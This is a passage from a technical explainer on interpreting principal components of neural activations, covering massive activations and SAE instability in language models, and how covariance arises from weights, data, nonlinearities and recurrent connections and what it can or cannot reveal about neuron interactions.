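A penalty on the amounts should discourage such combinations. Two directions that are each 60 degrees from PC1 need a total amount of $2a$, compared with $a$ for a single direction along PC1. In GPT-2, the penalty raised sharing between runs among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error, but 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with PC1. The penalty made different runs divide PC1 among features more consistently, but it didn't reduce PC1 to a single feature.

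The main remedy is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Sharing across all features remained between 44% and 68%, so PC1 explains the instability of the most important features but not most of the disagreement between SAEs.

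### Why both figures for Llama are right

The two Llama results differ partly because Wang and colleagues used the singular-value form of effective rank. If PC1 has 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 components share the rest equally, the participation ratio is only 1.06, but this form of effective rank is about 2,760, or 67% of the full dimension.

That is the highest value possible when PC1 explains 97% of the variance, but Wang and colleagues measured 3,611 at layer 15, so the counting method can't explain the whole gap. They excluded vectors more than five standard deviations longer than the mean, which would remove tokens with massive activations. Delisle and Tan show how much such tokens matter by repeating PCA without the first token of each text.

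| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With its usual settings, Llama-3.1-8B has no dominant component once the first token is removed, which is compatible with a high effective rank. This result depends on a special marker that Llama's software normally puts at the start of every text. Without the marker (second row), PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first token is removed, presumably because later tokens then have massive activations as well.

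### Checks before interpreting PC1

1. Compare the lengths of the centred activation vectors and see which tokens have the longest ones. In DINOv2-base, the longest vector was 57 times the median length.
2. Count how many neurons contribute to PC1. Its squared weights add up to 1, so $1/\sum_i v_i^4$ gives a soft count. It would be 4,096 if all the neurons in a layer of that size had equal weights, and it is about 1.6 in the LLaMA2-7B example.
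3. Repeat PCA without first tokens, then without special tokens, and then without unusually long vectors. In Qwen3-8B, dropping the 0.8% of tokens with vectors over five times the median length reduced PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.
4. Standardise the neurons only after removing those tokens. In the LLaMA2-7B example with 128-token texts, one massive coordinate has a standard deviation of about 225. Dividing by it would shrink that neuron's ordinary variation from 0.5 to about 0.002.
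5. Try texts of different lengths. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with 128-token texts, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049.
6. Replace each token's PC1 score with the average score for its position in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left the prediction loss at 2.60, whereas using one average for all positions raised it to 4.61. The PC1 scores that mattered to the model's predictions therefore depended on position and hardly at all on what the text said.

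Dropping the long vectors is useful for studying ordinary tokens, but a description of the whole network still has to include them. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 without these vectors and tested the SAEs on all tokens, the squared error was 3.5 times the total variance.

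## Where covariance between neurons comes from

Covariance between neurons depends on both the network's weights and its inputs. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first token of each text, PC1's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%, although the weights stayed the same. For simple layers, we can calculate the covariance exactly from the weights and inputs.

### Layers whose neurons have no connections to each other

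In a feedforward layer, signals only pass from one layer to the next, and no neuron has a connection to another neuron in its own layer. Ignore the nonlinear function for now, so that $h = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the layer's input and row $i$ of $W$ holds the weights $w_i$ of neuron $i$. Subtracting the means removes the offset $b$ and leaves $h - \bar h = W(x - \bar x)$. The covariance matrix is therefore

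$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t W(x_t-\bar x)(x_t-\bar x)^\top W^\top = W S W^\top$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a single pair of neurons,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_j) = w_i^\top S\, w_j = \sum_k\sum_l W_{ik}\,S_{kl}\,W_{jl}$$

The terms with $k = l$ come from inputs that feed both neurons, and the terms with $k \neq l$ come from different inputs that covary. Two neurons can covary because of either kind of term or both, and the two kinds can also cancel.

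If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Random weight vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/64 (0.016), positive or negative. In an untrained layer of 4,096 neurons, even chance correlations this small can reduce the participation ratio to half the number of neurons.

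Neurons in a wide layer also covary because they outnumber their inputs. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP often has four times as many neurons as inputs. The neurons' covariance matrix before the nonlinear function, $WSW^\top$, can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than there are inputs, so at least three quarters of its eigenvalues must be zero, whatever the network has learned.

### The same weights with different data

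Suppose two neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + x_3$$

from three independent inputs with variance 1. Each neuron has a variance of 2. Only $x_2$ feeds both, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5, with no link between them.

If the weights stay the same but the data change so that $x_3 = -x_1$, the second neuron becomes $x_2 - x_1$, and the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(x_2) - \mathrm{Var}(x_1) = 0$. The shared input $x_2$ still contributes 1, but the negative covariance between $x_1$ and $x_3$ cancels it. If $x_3 = x_1$ instead, the neurons are identical.

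| Third input | Correlation | Eigenvalues | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 75% |
| $x_3 = -x_1$ | 0 | 2 and 2 | 50% |
| $x_3 = x_1$ | 1 | 4 and 0 | 100% |

With the same weights, PC1 can explain anything from half of the variance to all of it.

If we know the weights and variances of enough neurons, we can also solve the formula for $S$. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, the red and green values of a pixel. Three neurons have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and variances 4, 1 and 7. The third variance equals $4 + 1 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{red}, \text{green})$, so the covariance is 1.

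Many image networks store their neurons' variances for normalisation. In one of the paper's tasks, the inputs were the 12 colour values of a small block of pixels. Their covariance matrix $S$ has 78 distinct entries, and the weights and stored variances of 96 neurons were enough to determine all of them without any photographs. The weights alone would not have been enough, since they are compatible with any $S$.

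### What a ReLU does to covariance

A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but it still changes the covariances. The change is easiest to calculate if the values entering the ReLU have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) joint distribution. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ before the ReLU, the covariance afterwards is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho) - 1}{2\pi}$$

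Each neuron's variance falls from 1 to 0.341.

| Correlation before | Covariance after | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.47 |
| −0.5 | −0.105 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 1 |

The ReLU shrinks negative correlations the most. When two neurons have exactly opposite pre-activations, the ReLU sets one to zero whenever the other is active, which discards the negative values that would have mirrored the active neuron.

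The correlation after the ReLU also depends on the neurons' means. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derived an exact formula for Gaussian values with any means and variances. If both means are one standard deviation above zero, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.48. If both are one standard deviation below zero, it becomes 0.31, because the ReLU sets most values to zero. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an infinite series that also covers other nonlinear functions, including the smooth function GELU.

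A ReLU can weaken a correlation between Gaussian values but can't strengthen or create one. It can do either when the values aren't Gaussian. Suppose $x_3 = -x_1$, as above, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is then equally likely to be (2, 0), (0, −2), (0, 2) or (−2, 0), and the correlation is zero. After a ReLU, the four cases become (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The neurons are never active together, and their correlation is −1/3.

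A weighted sum of many inputs is often close to Gaussian, but training can create dependencies that make it less so. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, followed means and covariances through small networks under the Gaussian assumption and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. The errors were small in 50 random and 50 trained networks, though they grew with depth and were larger after training.

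### Groups in the data

The inputs often fall into groups, such as topics, languages or classes of image. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $p_g$ of the data, with mean activations $\mu_g$ and covariance matrix $C_g$, the total covariance is

$$C = \sum_g p_g\,C_g + \sum_g p_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)(\mu_g-\mu)^\top$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The first sum is the average covariance within groups. The second is the covariance of the group means, and it can be large even if no two neurons covary within any group.

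Fischer and colleagues used a dataset that shows this well. One of its two classes consists of two equal clusters, centred on (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Within each cluster, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.05. Across both clusters, each coordinate has a variance of 0.3 and their covariance is 0.25, so their correlation is 0.83. The other class has clusters at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and its correlation is −0.83. Over the whole dataset, the correlation is zero. The correlation between the same two coordinates therefore depends on whether we analyse one cluster, one class or the whole dataset.

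With only two groups, the second sum simplifies to $f(1-f)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$, where $f$ is the fraction of inputs in one group and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s means in the two groups. Even a rare group can noticeably change the covariance. Suppose two neurons with variance 1 are otherwise uncorrelated, and a topic that covers 1% of tokens raises both by 5. Their covariance becomes $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 25 \approx 0.25$, and their correlation about 0.2. Massive activations are an extreme case in which the first tokens are the rare group.

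Group means and overlapping weights can contribute at the same time. Suppose a layer without a nonlinear function takes in data from two equal clusters centred on $m$ and $-m$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction around each centre. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_j) = (w_i^\top m)(w_j^\top m) + \sigma^2\, w_i^\top w_j$$

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) uses an expression with the same two terms. The second term is zero when two neurons have perpendicular weights, but the neurons still covary if the difference between the clusters affects both.

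For text, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation vector into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\text{pos}_t$ is the average deviation from $\mu$ at position $t$ over all texts, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation in text $c$ over all positions, and the last part is the remainder. If all texts have the same length, the covariance matrix is exactly the sum of the covariance matrices of the last three parts.

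The text averages clustered by topic. In GPT-2 on web pages, their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. The separation was much weaker in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where the similarities were 0.60 and 0.47. Position mattered more in GPT-2 than in Llama 2. On the same web text, the ratio of the position part's largest singular value to that of all the centred activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. Two neurons in GPT-2 can therefore covary strongly because both change with position, whatever the text is about.

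Subtracting each text's average activations before PCA removes the covariance due to topic. Some of that covariance may be of interest, though, because a network that handles topics well should have different activations for different topics.

### Recurrent networks, where neurons do drive each other

In a recurrent network, neurons have connections to other neurons in the same population, as in the brain. The simplest model is linear, with each neuron's activity equal to a weighted sum of the others' activity plus random noise:

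$$h = Wh + \varepsilon$$

Moving $Wh$ to the left gives $(I - W)h = \varepsilon$, so $h = (I-W)^{-1}\varepsilon$. If the noise has covariance matrix $D$,

$$C = (I-W)^{-1}\, D\, (I-W)^{-\top}$$

where the last factor is the transpose of the first. This has the same form as $WSW^\top$, with noise as the input and $(I-W)^{-1}$ as the weights.

If all the eigenvalues of $W$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the inverse can be written as a sum over paths of every length:

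$$(I-W)^{-1} = I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

*How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011) uses this series to trace correlations back to the connections between neurons. Multiplying out the series gives terms such as $WD$, for direct connections, $W^2D$, for connections through one other neuron, and $WDW^\top$, for a third neuron that drives both members of a pair.

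Consider a chain in which neuron 1 drives neuron 2 and neuron 2 drives neuron 3, each with a weight of 0.5, and every neuron has independent noise of variance 1. Then

$$h_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.5\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad h_3 = 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\,\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

Neurons 1 and 3 have no direct connection, but their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.22. Neurons 2 and 3 have a covariance of 0.625, of which 0.5 comes from neuron 2's noise passing along their direct connection and 0.125 comes from neuron 1's noise, which reaches both.

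Loops amplify correlations. If neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5 and neuron 2 does not drive neuron 1, their correlation is 0.45. If each drives the other with a weight of 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, and with weights of 0.9 it is 0.994. As the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix approaches 1, long paths contribute almost as much as short ones.

The pattern of wiring affects how correlations vary between pairs of neurons. Pernice and colleagues found that indirect paths in random networks can produce a wide range of correlations with a low average, whereas networks with highly connected hubs often have a high average. *Hidden Connectivity Structures Control Collective Network Dynamics* (Tiberi, Dahmen and Helias, 2023) showed that the slope of the eigenspectrum can depend on how many eigenvalues of $W$ lie near the limit of stability. This number can differ between networks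 even if the statistics of their individual connections are nearly the same.

These results assume a linear model, but real neurons are not linear. In *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks*, Grytskyy, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2013) showed that several common neuron models can be approximated by linear ones when activity fluctuates only a little around a steady level. The approximation is less reliable when fluctuations are large.

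Each layer of a transformer can pass information from one coordinate of the residual stream to another through what it adds to the stream, even though the stream isn't recurrent. Suppose a layer adds roughly $Mh$, a linear function of the token's current vector $h$, ignoring what attention brings from other tokens. The covariance matrix then changes from $S$ to $(I+M)\,S\,(I+M)^\top$. If the layer adds half of coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variances then have a correlation of 0.45, as with the one-way connection above. Over many layers, these effects multiply along paths through several coordinates.

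### Signal and noise covariance

A brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. Neuroscientists therefore present each stimulus many times and divide the covariance into two parts. If $r_i(s,T)$ is the response of neuron $i$ to stimulus $s$ on trial $T$, and $\bar r_i(s)$ is its average over trials,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(\bar r_i(s), \bar r_j(s)\big)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\big\langle \mathrm{Cov}_T\big(r_i(s,T), r_j(s,T)\big)\big\rangle_s}_{\text{noise}}$$

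where the angle brackets are an average over stimuli. Signal covariance is positive if two neurons tend to prefer the same stimuli. Noise covariance is positive if they tend to respond more than usual on the same trials. This is the formula for groups again, with each stimulus as a group.

*Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira, 2017) applies this division to recordings of 46 to 99 neurons at a time in the auditory cortex of mice that heard each of 65 sounds 15 times. In the paper's models, noise that arises inside a neuron adds only to that neuron's variance if the circuit is feedforward, but if the circuit is recurrent, the noise spreads to other neurons and adds to the covariances as well.

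Measuring noise covariance requires recording both neurons on the same trials. Sorochynskyi, Deny and colleagues (2021, *Predicting synchronous firing of large neural populations from sequential recordings*) studied one type of cell in the rat retina while repeatedly showing the same flickering checkerboard. Noise correlations were strong between nearby cells and very weak between distant ones. Taking one cell's responses from a different session with the same checkerboard would have preserved the signal covariance but removed the noise covariance.

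Most artificial networks have no noise of this kind. After training, a network's activations are a deterministic function of its input, as *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) points out. Showing such a network the same photograph 15 times gives 15 identical activation vectors, so the noise covariance is zero and all the covariance is signal covariance. This also holds for a deterministic recurrent network that starts from the same state each time. Its internal connections still shape the covariance, but the variation comes from differences between inputs.

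Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, is an exception because it creates real noise while it is on. A language model that picks its next word at random can also turn the same prompt into different texts and therefore different activations, but once the text is fixed, the activations are too.

Even in a deterministic network, some covariance can count as noise if only part of the input is fixed. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* distinguishes internal noise, which remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed, from external "noise", which comes from irrelevant properties of the stimulus. For example, if the stimulus is "a cat", differences in pose and lighting between photographs are external noise.

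The division between signal and noise covariance depends on what the researcher chooses to hold fixed. In the class with clusters at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), the covariance was 0.25. All of it is signal covariance if each cluster is a stimulus, because the coordinates are uncorrelated within a cluster, and all of it is noise covariance if the whole class is one stimulus.

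## What covariance can and cannot show about interaction

If we know a network's weights and inputs, we can calculate its covariance matrix. Researchers often want to do the reverse and infer from the covariance matrix how the neurons interact. This is much harder, because very different networks can have the same covariance matrix.

### Four meanings of "interaction"

People who say that two neurons interact may mean any of the following:

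- Statistical dependence: knowing one neuron's activation changes what we should expect of the other's.
- Shared drive: something upstream affects both neurons and makes them vary together.
- Direct causal connection: changing one neuron's activation changes the other's without going through a third neuron.
- Joint effect: one neuron's effect on a later computation depends on the other neuron's value.

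A nonzero covariance that isn't due to sampling error shows that two neurons' activations are statistically dependent, but not that one neuron directly influences the other or that the two are connected. In neuroscience, Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya (2017), in *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, call statistical dependence "functional connectivity", the direct influence of one neuron on another "effective connectivity", and the physical synapses "anatomical connectivity". They warn that two neurons with a common input can appear connected when they aren't. A real synapse can also go undetected if the sending neuron is silent during the recording.

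The covariance matrix reveals little about how neurons interact. For example, the 100 neurons with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair could have no connections between them, if each neuron's activation is the sum of a shared signal with variance 0.5 and its own independent noise with variance 0.5.

Another network has no shared signal. Every neuron receives independent noise of variance 0.5091 and drives each of the others with a weight of 0.009087. In the linear model $h = Wh + \varepsilon$, the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are

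$$\frac{0.5091}{(1 - 99 \times 0.009087)^2} \approx 50.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5091}{(1 + 0.009087)^2} \approx 0.5$$

with the smaller value repeated 99 times. The unconnected network has the same eigenvalues and the same eigenvectors. If all the signals are Gaussian, the two networks produce exactly the same distribution of activation vectors, so collecting more vectors would never tell them apart.

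An intervention would distinguish the two networks. In both networks, if we observe neuron 1 at 1 above its mean, our best guess for every other neuron is 0.5 above its mean. If we instead force neuron 1 to that value, the other neurons in the unconnected network stay at their means on average. In the recurrent network, they rise by an average of $h$, where $h = 0.009087\,(1 + 98h)$, so $h \approx 0.083$.

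### Collective modes and neural manifolds

Many researchers still see principal components as more than a summary of the data, and they have reasons. Cocco and colleagues present a component as a minimal model of interacting variables. They start with independent neurons of variance 1 and raise the variance along one unit direction $e$ by an amount $s$:

$$C = I + s\,ee^\top$$

Any two neurons with nonzero weights in $e$ now covary, and Cocco and colleagues call $e$ a collective mode. In a Gaussian distribution with this covariance matrix, neurons $i$ and $j$ have a coupling of $\frac{s}{1+s}\,e_i e_j$. A coupling, which physicists call an interaction, is a term in the probability formula that makes some combinations of activations more likely than others. The coupling is the same in both directions, so we can't use it to determine which neuron affects the other, or whether either does.

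The same lecture notes describe the restricted Boltzmann machine, a model in which hidden units drive the observed neurons and the observed neurons have no couplings with each other. Averaging over the hidden units makes the observed neurons look coupled, so a collective mode could come from shared drive alone.

Neuroscientists often use PCA to find a neural manifold, the low-dimensional region in which a population's activity stays. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) start from the view that the connections in a brain circuit give rise to the manifold's components, which they call neural modes. In this view, the modes are the basic units of computation, and a single neuron gives only a partial glimpse of them.

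In one study, researchers recorded about 66 neural units at a time from the motor cortex of three macaques during several wrist and grasping tasks. Individual units behaved very differently from task to task, with an average correlation between a unit's activity in two tasks of 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The principal components changed much less. Twelve components explained about 73% of the variance within a task, and the top 12 from one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own top 12 did. The components of muscle activity were less stable than those of neural activity, so similar movements don't fully explain why the neural components were stable.

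Gallego and colleagues argue that such stable modes are unlikely to be mere by-products of the tasks, but they call this evidence indirect because they didn't examine the connections. Stable inputs from other brain areas could also keep the modes stable. Gallego and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the manifolds for reaching and treadmill walking in mice were perpendicular. They attribute this to motor cortex being less directly involved in walking. That is plausible, but it means the manifold depends on what the animal is doing as well as on the wiring.

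*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger evidence because it reports an experimental intervention. Two macaques moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, which converted the activity of 85 to 91 units in motor cortex into cursor velocity. At the start of each day, the researchers identified ten directions that captured most of the shared variation, using factor analysis, a relative of PCA that sets aside each neuron's private variance. They then changed the conversion. The monkeys regained good control within hours when they could use new combinations of the existing directions, but their performance stayed poor when they needed patterns outside those directions. The researchers had matched the two kinds of change for initial difficulty and checked several other possible explanations.

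The covariance at the start of the day therefore predicted what the animals could learn later that day, which is good evidence that the circuit limits the patterns it can produce. But it isn't evidence that a given pair of covarying neurons is directly connected. In the paper's three-neuron illustration, one pair covaries because of a common input and another because of an indirect inhibitory connection.

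Dahmen and colleagues make a more recent argument from the spread of covariances, which varied widely around a small average in recordings from mouse visual cortex. They note that a few signals related to behaviour can produce a large average, whereas a wide spread may come from strong recurrent connections. Their network model reproduced the low participation ratio of the recordings. In a second version with weaker recurrence but the same average covariance and the same spread of variances, the participation ratio didn't level off in the same way as the network grew. They also found that connection patterns that should affect dimensionality under their theory were common in data on more than 32,000 pairs of neurons from mice and humans. This is a good case that recurrence matters in cortex, but it depends on a circuit model and separate synaptic measurements, which the covariance matrix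 doesn't provide.

### The same components from different wiring

Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied a network simple enough to work out exactly when its wiring affects PC1. Its connections are

$$W = k\,m n^\top$$

where $m$ and $n$ are unit vectors. The network feeds the amount of activity along $n$, multiplied by $k$, back along $m$.

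Suppose the only input is one fluctuating signal, which reaches the neurons in proportions given by a vector $u$. If $u$ is perpendicular to $n$, the input triggers no feedback, and the network behaves as if it had no connections. PC1 is then $u$ and explains all the variance, however strong the connections are. If $u$ is not perpendicular to $n$, activity also spreads along $m$, and the principal components become mixtures of $u$ and $m$.

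If each neuron instead receives its own independent noise, all the eigenvalues are equal except two, one larger and one smaller, whose components lie in the plane of $m$ and $n$. For perpendicular $m$ and $n$ and $k = 2$, the largest eigenvalue is 3.4 times the typical one and the smallest is 0.59 times it. A researcher who kept only the top components would discard the last one, which reflects the wiring just as PC1 does.

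*Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks* (Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner, 2026) explains how circuits with quite different layouts can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. It also finds that the layout restricts both the dynamics and the properties of single neurons, so activity can still rule out some circuits. *A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain, 2025) defines a manifold as the possible collective states of a population, given internal constraints such as connectivity and external ones such as behaviour. This is more defensible than attributing the manifold to connectivity alone. But a covariance matrix describes the states that occurred during a recording, which may be a small part of the possible states.

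### Partial correlation and the precision matrix

If two neurons are correlated only because both follow a third, the correlation should disappear once we account for the third. Partial correlation is the standard way to do this. For neurons $i$ and $j$, we make the best linear prediction of each from all the measured neurons except these two. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two prediction errors.

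We can get all the partial correlations at once from the precision matrix $P = C^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

$$\text{partial correlation of } i \text{ and } j = \frac{-P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}\,P_{jj}}}$$

In a Gaussian distribution, the coupling between neurons $i$ and $j$ is $-P_{ij}$, where $P$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. If $P_{ij}$ is zero, the two neurons are independent given the activations of all the others.

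In the chain where neuron 1 drives neuron 2 and neuron 2 drives neuron 3, each with a weight of 0.5 and independent noise of variance 1, neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.22. The precision matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1.25 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the zeros correctly show that neurons 1 and 3 have no direct connection.

For $N$ neurons with the same correlation $r$ between every pair, the partial correlation is

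$$\frac{r}{1 + (N-2)\,r}$$

| Neurons measured | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Suppose 100 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair is equally correlated. If PC1 explains half the variance, the partial correlation between any two neurons, meaning their correlation after accounting for the other 98, is only about 0.01. If a shared signal drives the neurons, it can be estimated almost perfectly from those 98. Accounting for them leaves the two neurons with a covariance of about 0.005, which comes from the small error in the estimate, and variances of about 0.5, so their partial correlation is about 0.01.

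This result doesn't prove that a shared signal is responsible. A recurrent network with the same covariance matrix has the same partial correlations, even though its neurons are directly connected. Tiny couplings between each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 neurons can together produce a large PC1.

### Why the top components reveal little about couplings

The precision matrix has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix, but each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ becomes $1/\lambda_k$:

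$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,V_{ik}V_{jk}$$

where $V_{ik}$ is the weight of neuron $i$ on component $k$. PC1 therefore has the smallest weight in this sum. For two neurons with eigenvalues 8 and 2, PC1 contributes $\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{1}{2} = 0.0625$ to $P_{12}$ and PC2 contributes $\frac{1}{2}\times\left(-\frac{1}{2}\right) = -0.25$.

Still, PC1 isn't irrelevant. In the collective-mode model, all the couplings follow the direction $e$, which is PC1. The products $V_{ik}V_{jk}$ add up to zero over all components when $i \neq j$, so we can subtract 1 from every weight without changing the result:

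$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{\lambda_k} - 1\right) V_{ik}V_{jk}$$

This version is useful if an ordinary direction has a variance of about 1, because a component with a variance of exactly 1 contributes nothing. A component with a variance of 10 has a weight of −0.9, and one with a variance of 1,000 has a weight of −0.999, so a hundredfold increase in variance barely changes the couplings. Reducing the variance from 0.1 to 0.01, however, raises the weight from 9 to 99. PC1's direction can therefore matter for the couplings, but its explained variance is a poor guide to their strength.

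Cocco and colleagues describe a case from biology where the components with the smallest eigenvalues are the informative ones. They looked at which amino acids vary together across the trypsin inhibitors, a family of related proteins. Two of these components each had nearly all its weight on two positions. In both cases, the two positions are far apart along the protein chain, but a chemical bridge joins them in the folded protein.

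Small eigenvalues are also hard to measure. Cocco and colleagues estimate the sampling error in the precision matrix at roughly $\sqrt{N/n}$ for $N$ neurons and $n$ independent samples. For 4,096 neurons, this error is about 0.3 with 40,960 samples and 0.02 with ten million. With fewer samples than neurons, $C$ has no inverse. In an MLP's hidden layer before the nonlinear function, $C$ has no inverse however many samples we take, because the layer has more neurons than its input has dimensions.

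### Drivers that nobody measured

Partial correlation can account only for neurons that somebody has measured. Let $z$ be a driver with variance 1, and let

$$A = z + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = z + \varepsilon_B$$

with independent noise of variance 1. The correlation between A and B is 0.5. If we record $z$, their partial correlation is 0. If we don't, it is 0.5, and the precision matrix contains a coupling between two neurons that have no effect on each other. Recording more neurons that follow $z$ shrinks the false coupling, as in the table above, but never removes it completely.

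Cocco and colleagues inferred couplings from a sample of cells in a simulated network of place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place. They used a method for neurons that are either on or off. It gave couplings of about 2 to 3 between cells with nearby preferred places, although the true coupling strength was 0.167. It also gave many negative couplings between distant cells, which came from a fixed limit on how many cells could be active at once.

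Measuring more neurons can also create a partial correlation. Suppose A and B are independent with variance 1, and a third neuron computes $A + B$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The correlation between A and B is zero, but their partial correlation given the third neuron is −0.5. If the third neuron's activation is high and A is low, B is probably high. An analysis that combines neurons from an earlier and a later layer could easily find such negative couplings between neurons that don't affect each other.

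### Errors that remain with unlimited data

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that connections inferred from neural activity can be false even with unlimited data from every neuron in a circuit. They simulated networks with known connections and tried to infer those connections from the activity. Even sophisticated methods were biased towards inferring connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected.

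According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the neurons in Das and Fiete's network formed a ring, and each had the same pattern of connections to the rest. A single number set the strength of all the connections, so they could strengthen the recurrence without changing which neurons connected to which. When the connections were strong, the network formed activity patterns of its own, and a wide range of inference methods inferred connections that didn't exist.

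Das and Fiete trace the error to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the model that the inference method assumes. A three-neuron example shows how a mismatch can cause such an error. Let $z$ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let A and B each equal $z^2$ plus independent noise of variance 2. A and B then have a correlation of 0.5. We record all three neurons, including the common driver $z$. But $z$ has zero covariance with $z^2$, so it predicts neither A nor B in a linear model. The partial correlation between A and B given $z$ therefore stays at 0.5, and more data won't change it.

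Das and Fiete propose pushing the network far from its usual state with a simple suppressive input and recording its activity shortly afterwards. They suggest that, with enough such data, plain correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. In an earlier version of the work, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, they also suggested injecting strong noise. The suppressive input is attractive because it doesn't require controlling many neurons individually, as Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) points out.

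*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that common methods produce systematic errors in models that combine the effects of stimuli, recorded neurons and unrecorded neurons. Choosing which connections to include, and only then estimating their strengths, reduced these errors.

In artificial networks, nobody needs to infer the connections because the weights are available. Two neurons in the same feedforward layer have no direct connection, whatever their covariance or partial correlation.

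### Zero covariance without independence

The neurons $z$ and $z^2$ have zero covariance even though one determines the other. This works for any $x$ whose distribution is symmetric around zero, as long as the averages exist:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2) = \overline{x^3} - \bar{x}\,\overline{x^2} = 0$$

because positive and negative values of $x^3$ cancel. If $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $x^2$ is 1, 0 or 1. PCA finds two uncorrelated directions and gives no sign that one neuron is a function of the other.

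Zero covariance doesn't imply independence in general, but it does for two neurons whose activations are jointly Gaussian, because their joint density is then a product of one factor for each neuron. It isn't enough for each neuron to be Gaussian by itself. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and a fair coin toss decides whether $y$ is $x$ or $-x$, both are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but they are dependent because they always have the same magnitude.

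Even true independence doesn't rule out a causal connection. Take the neuron $A = z + \varepsilon_A$ from before and let A drive B, while $z$ pushes B the other way:

$$B = 0.5A - z + \varepsilon_B$$

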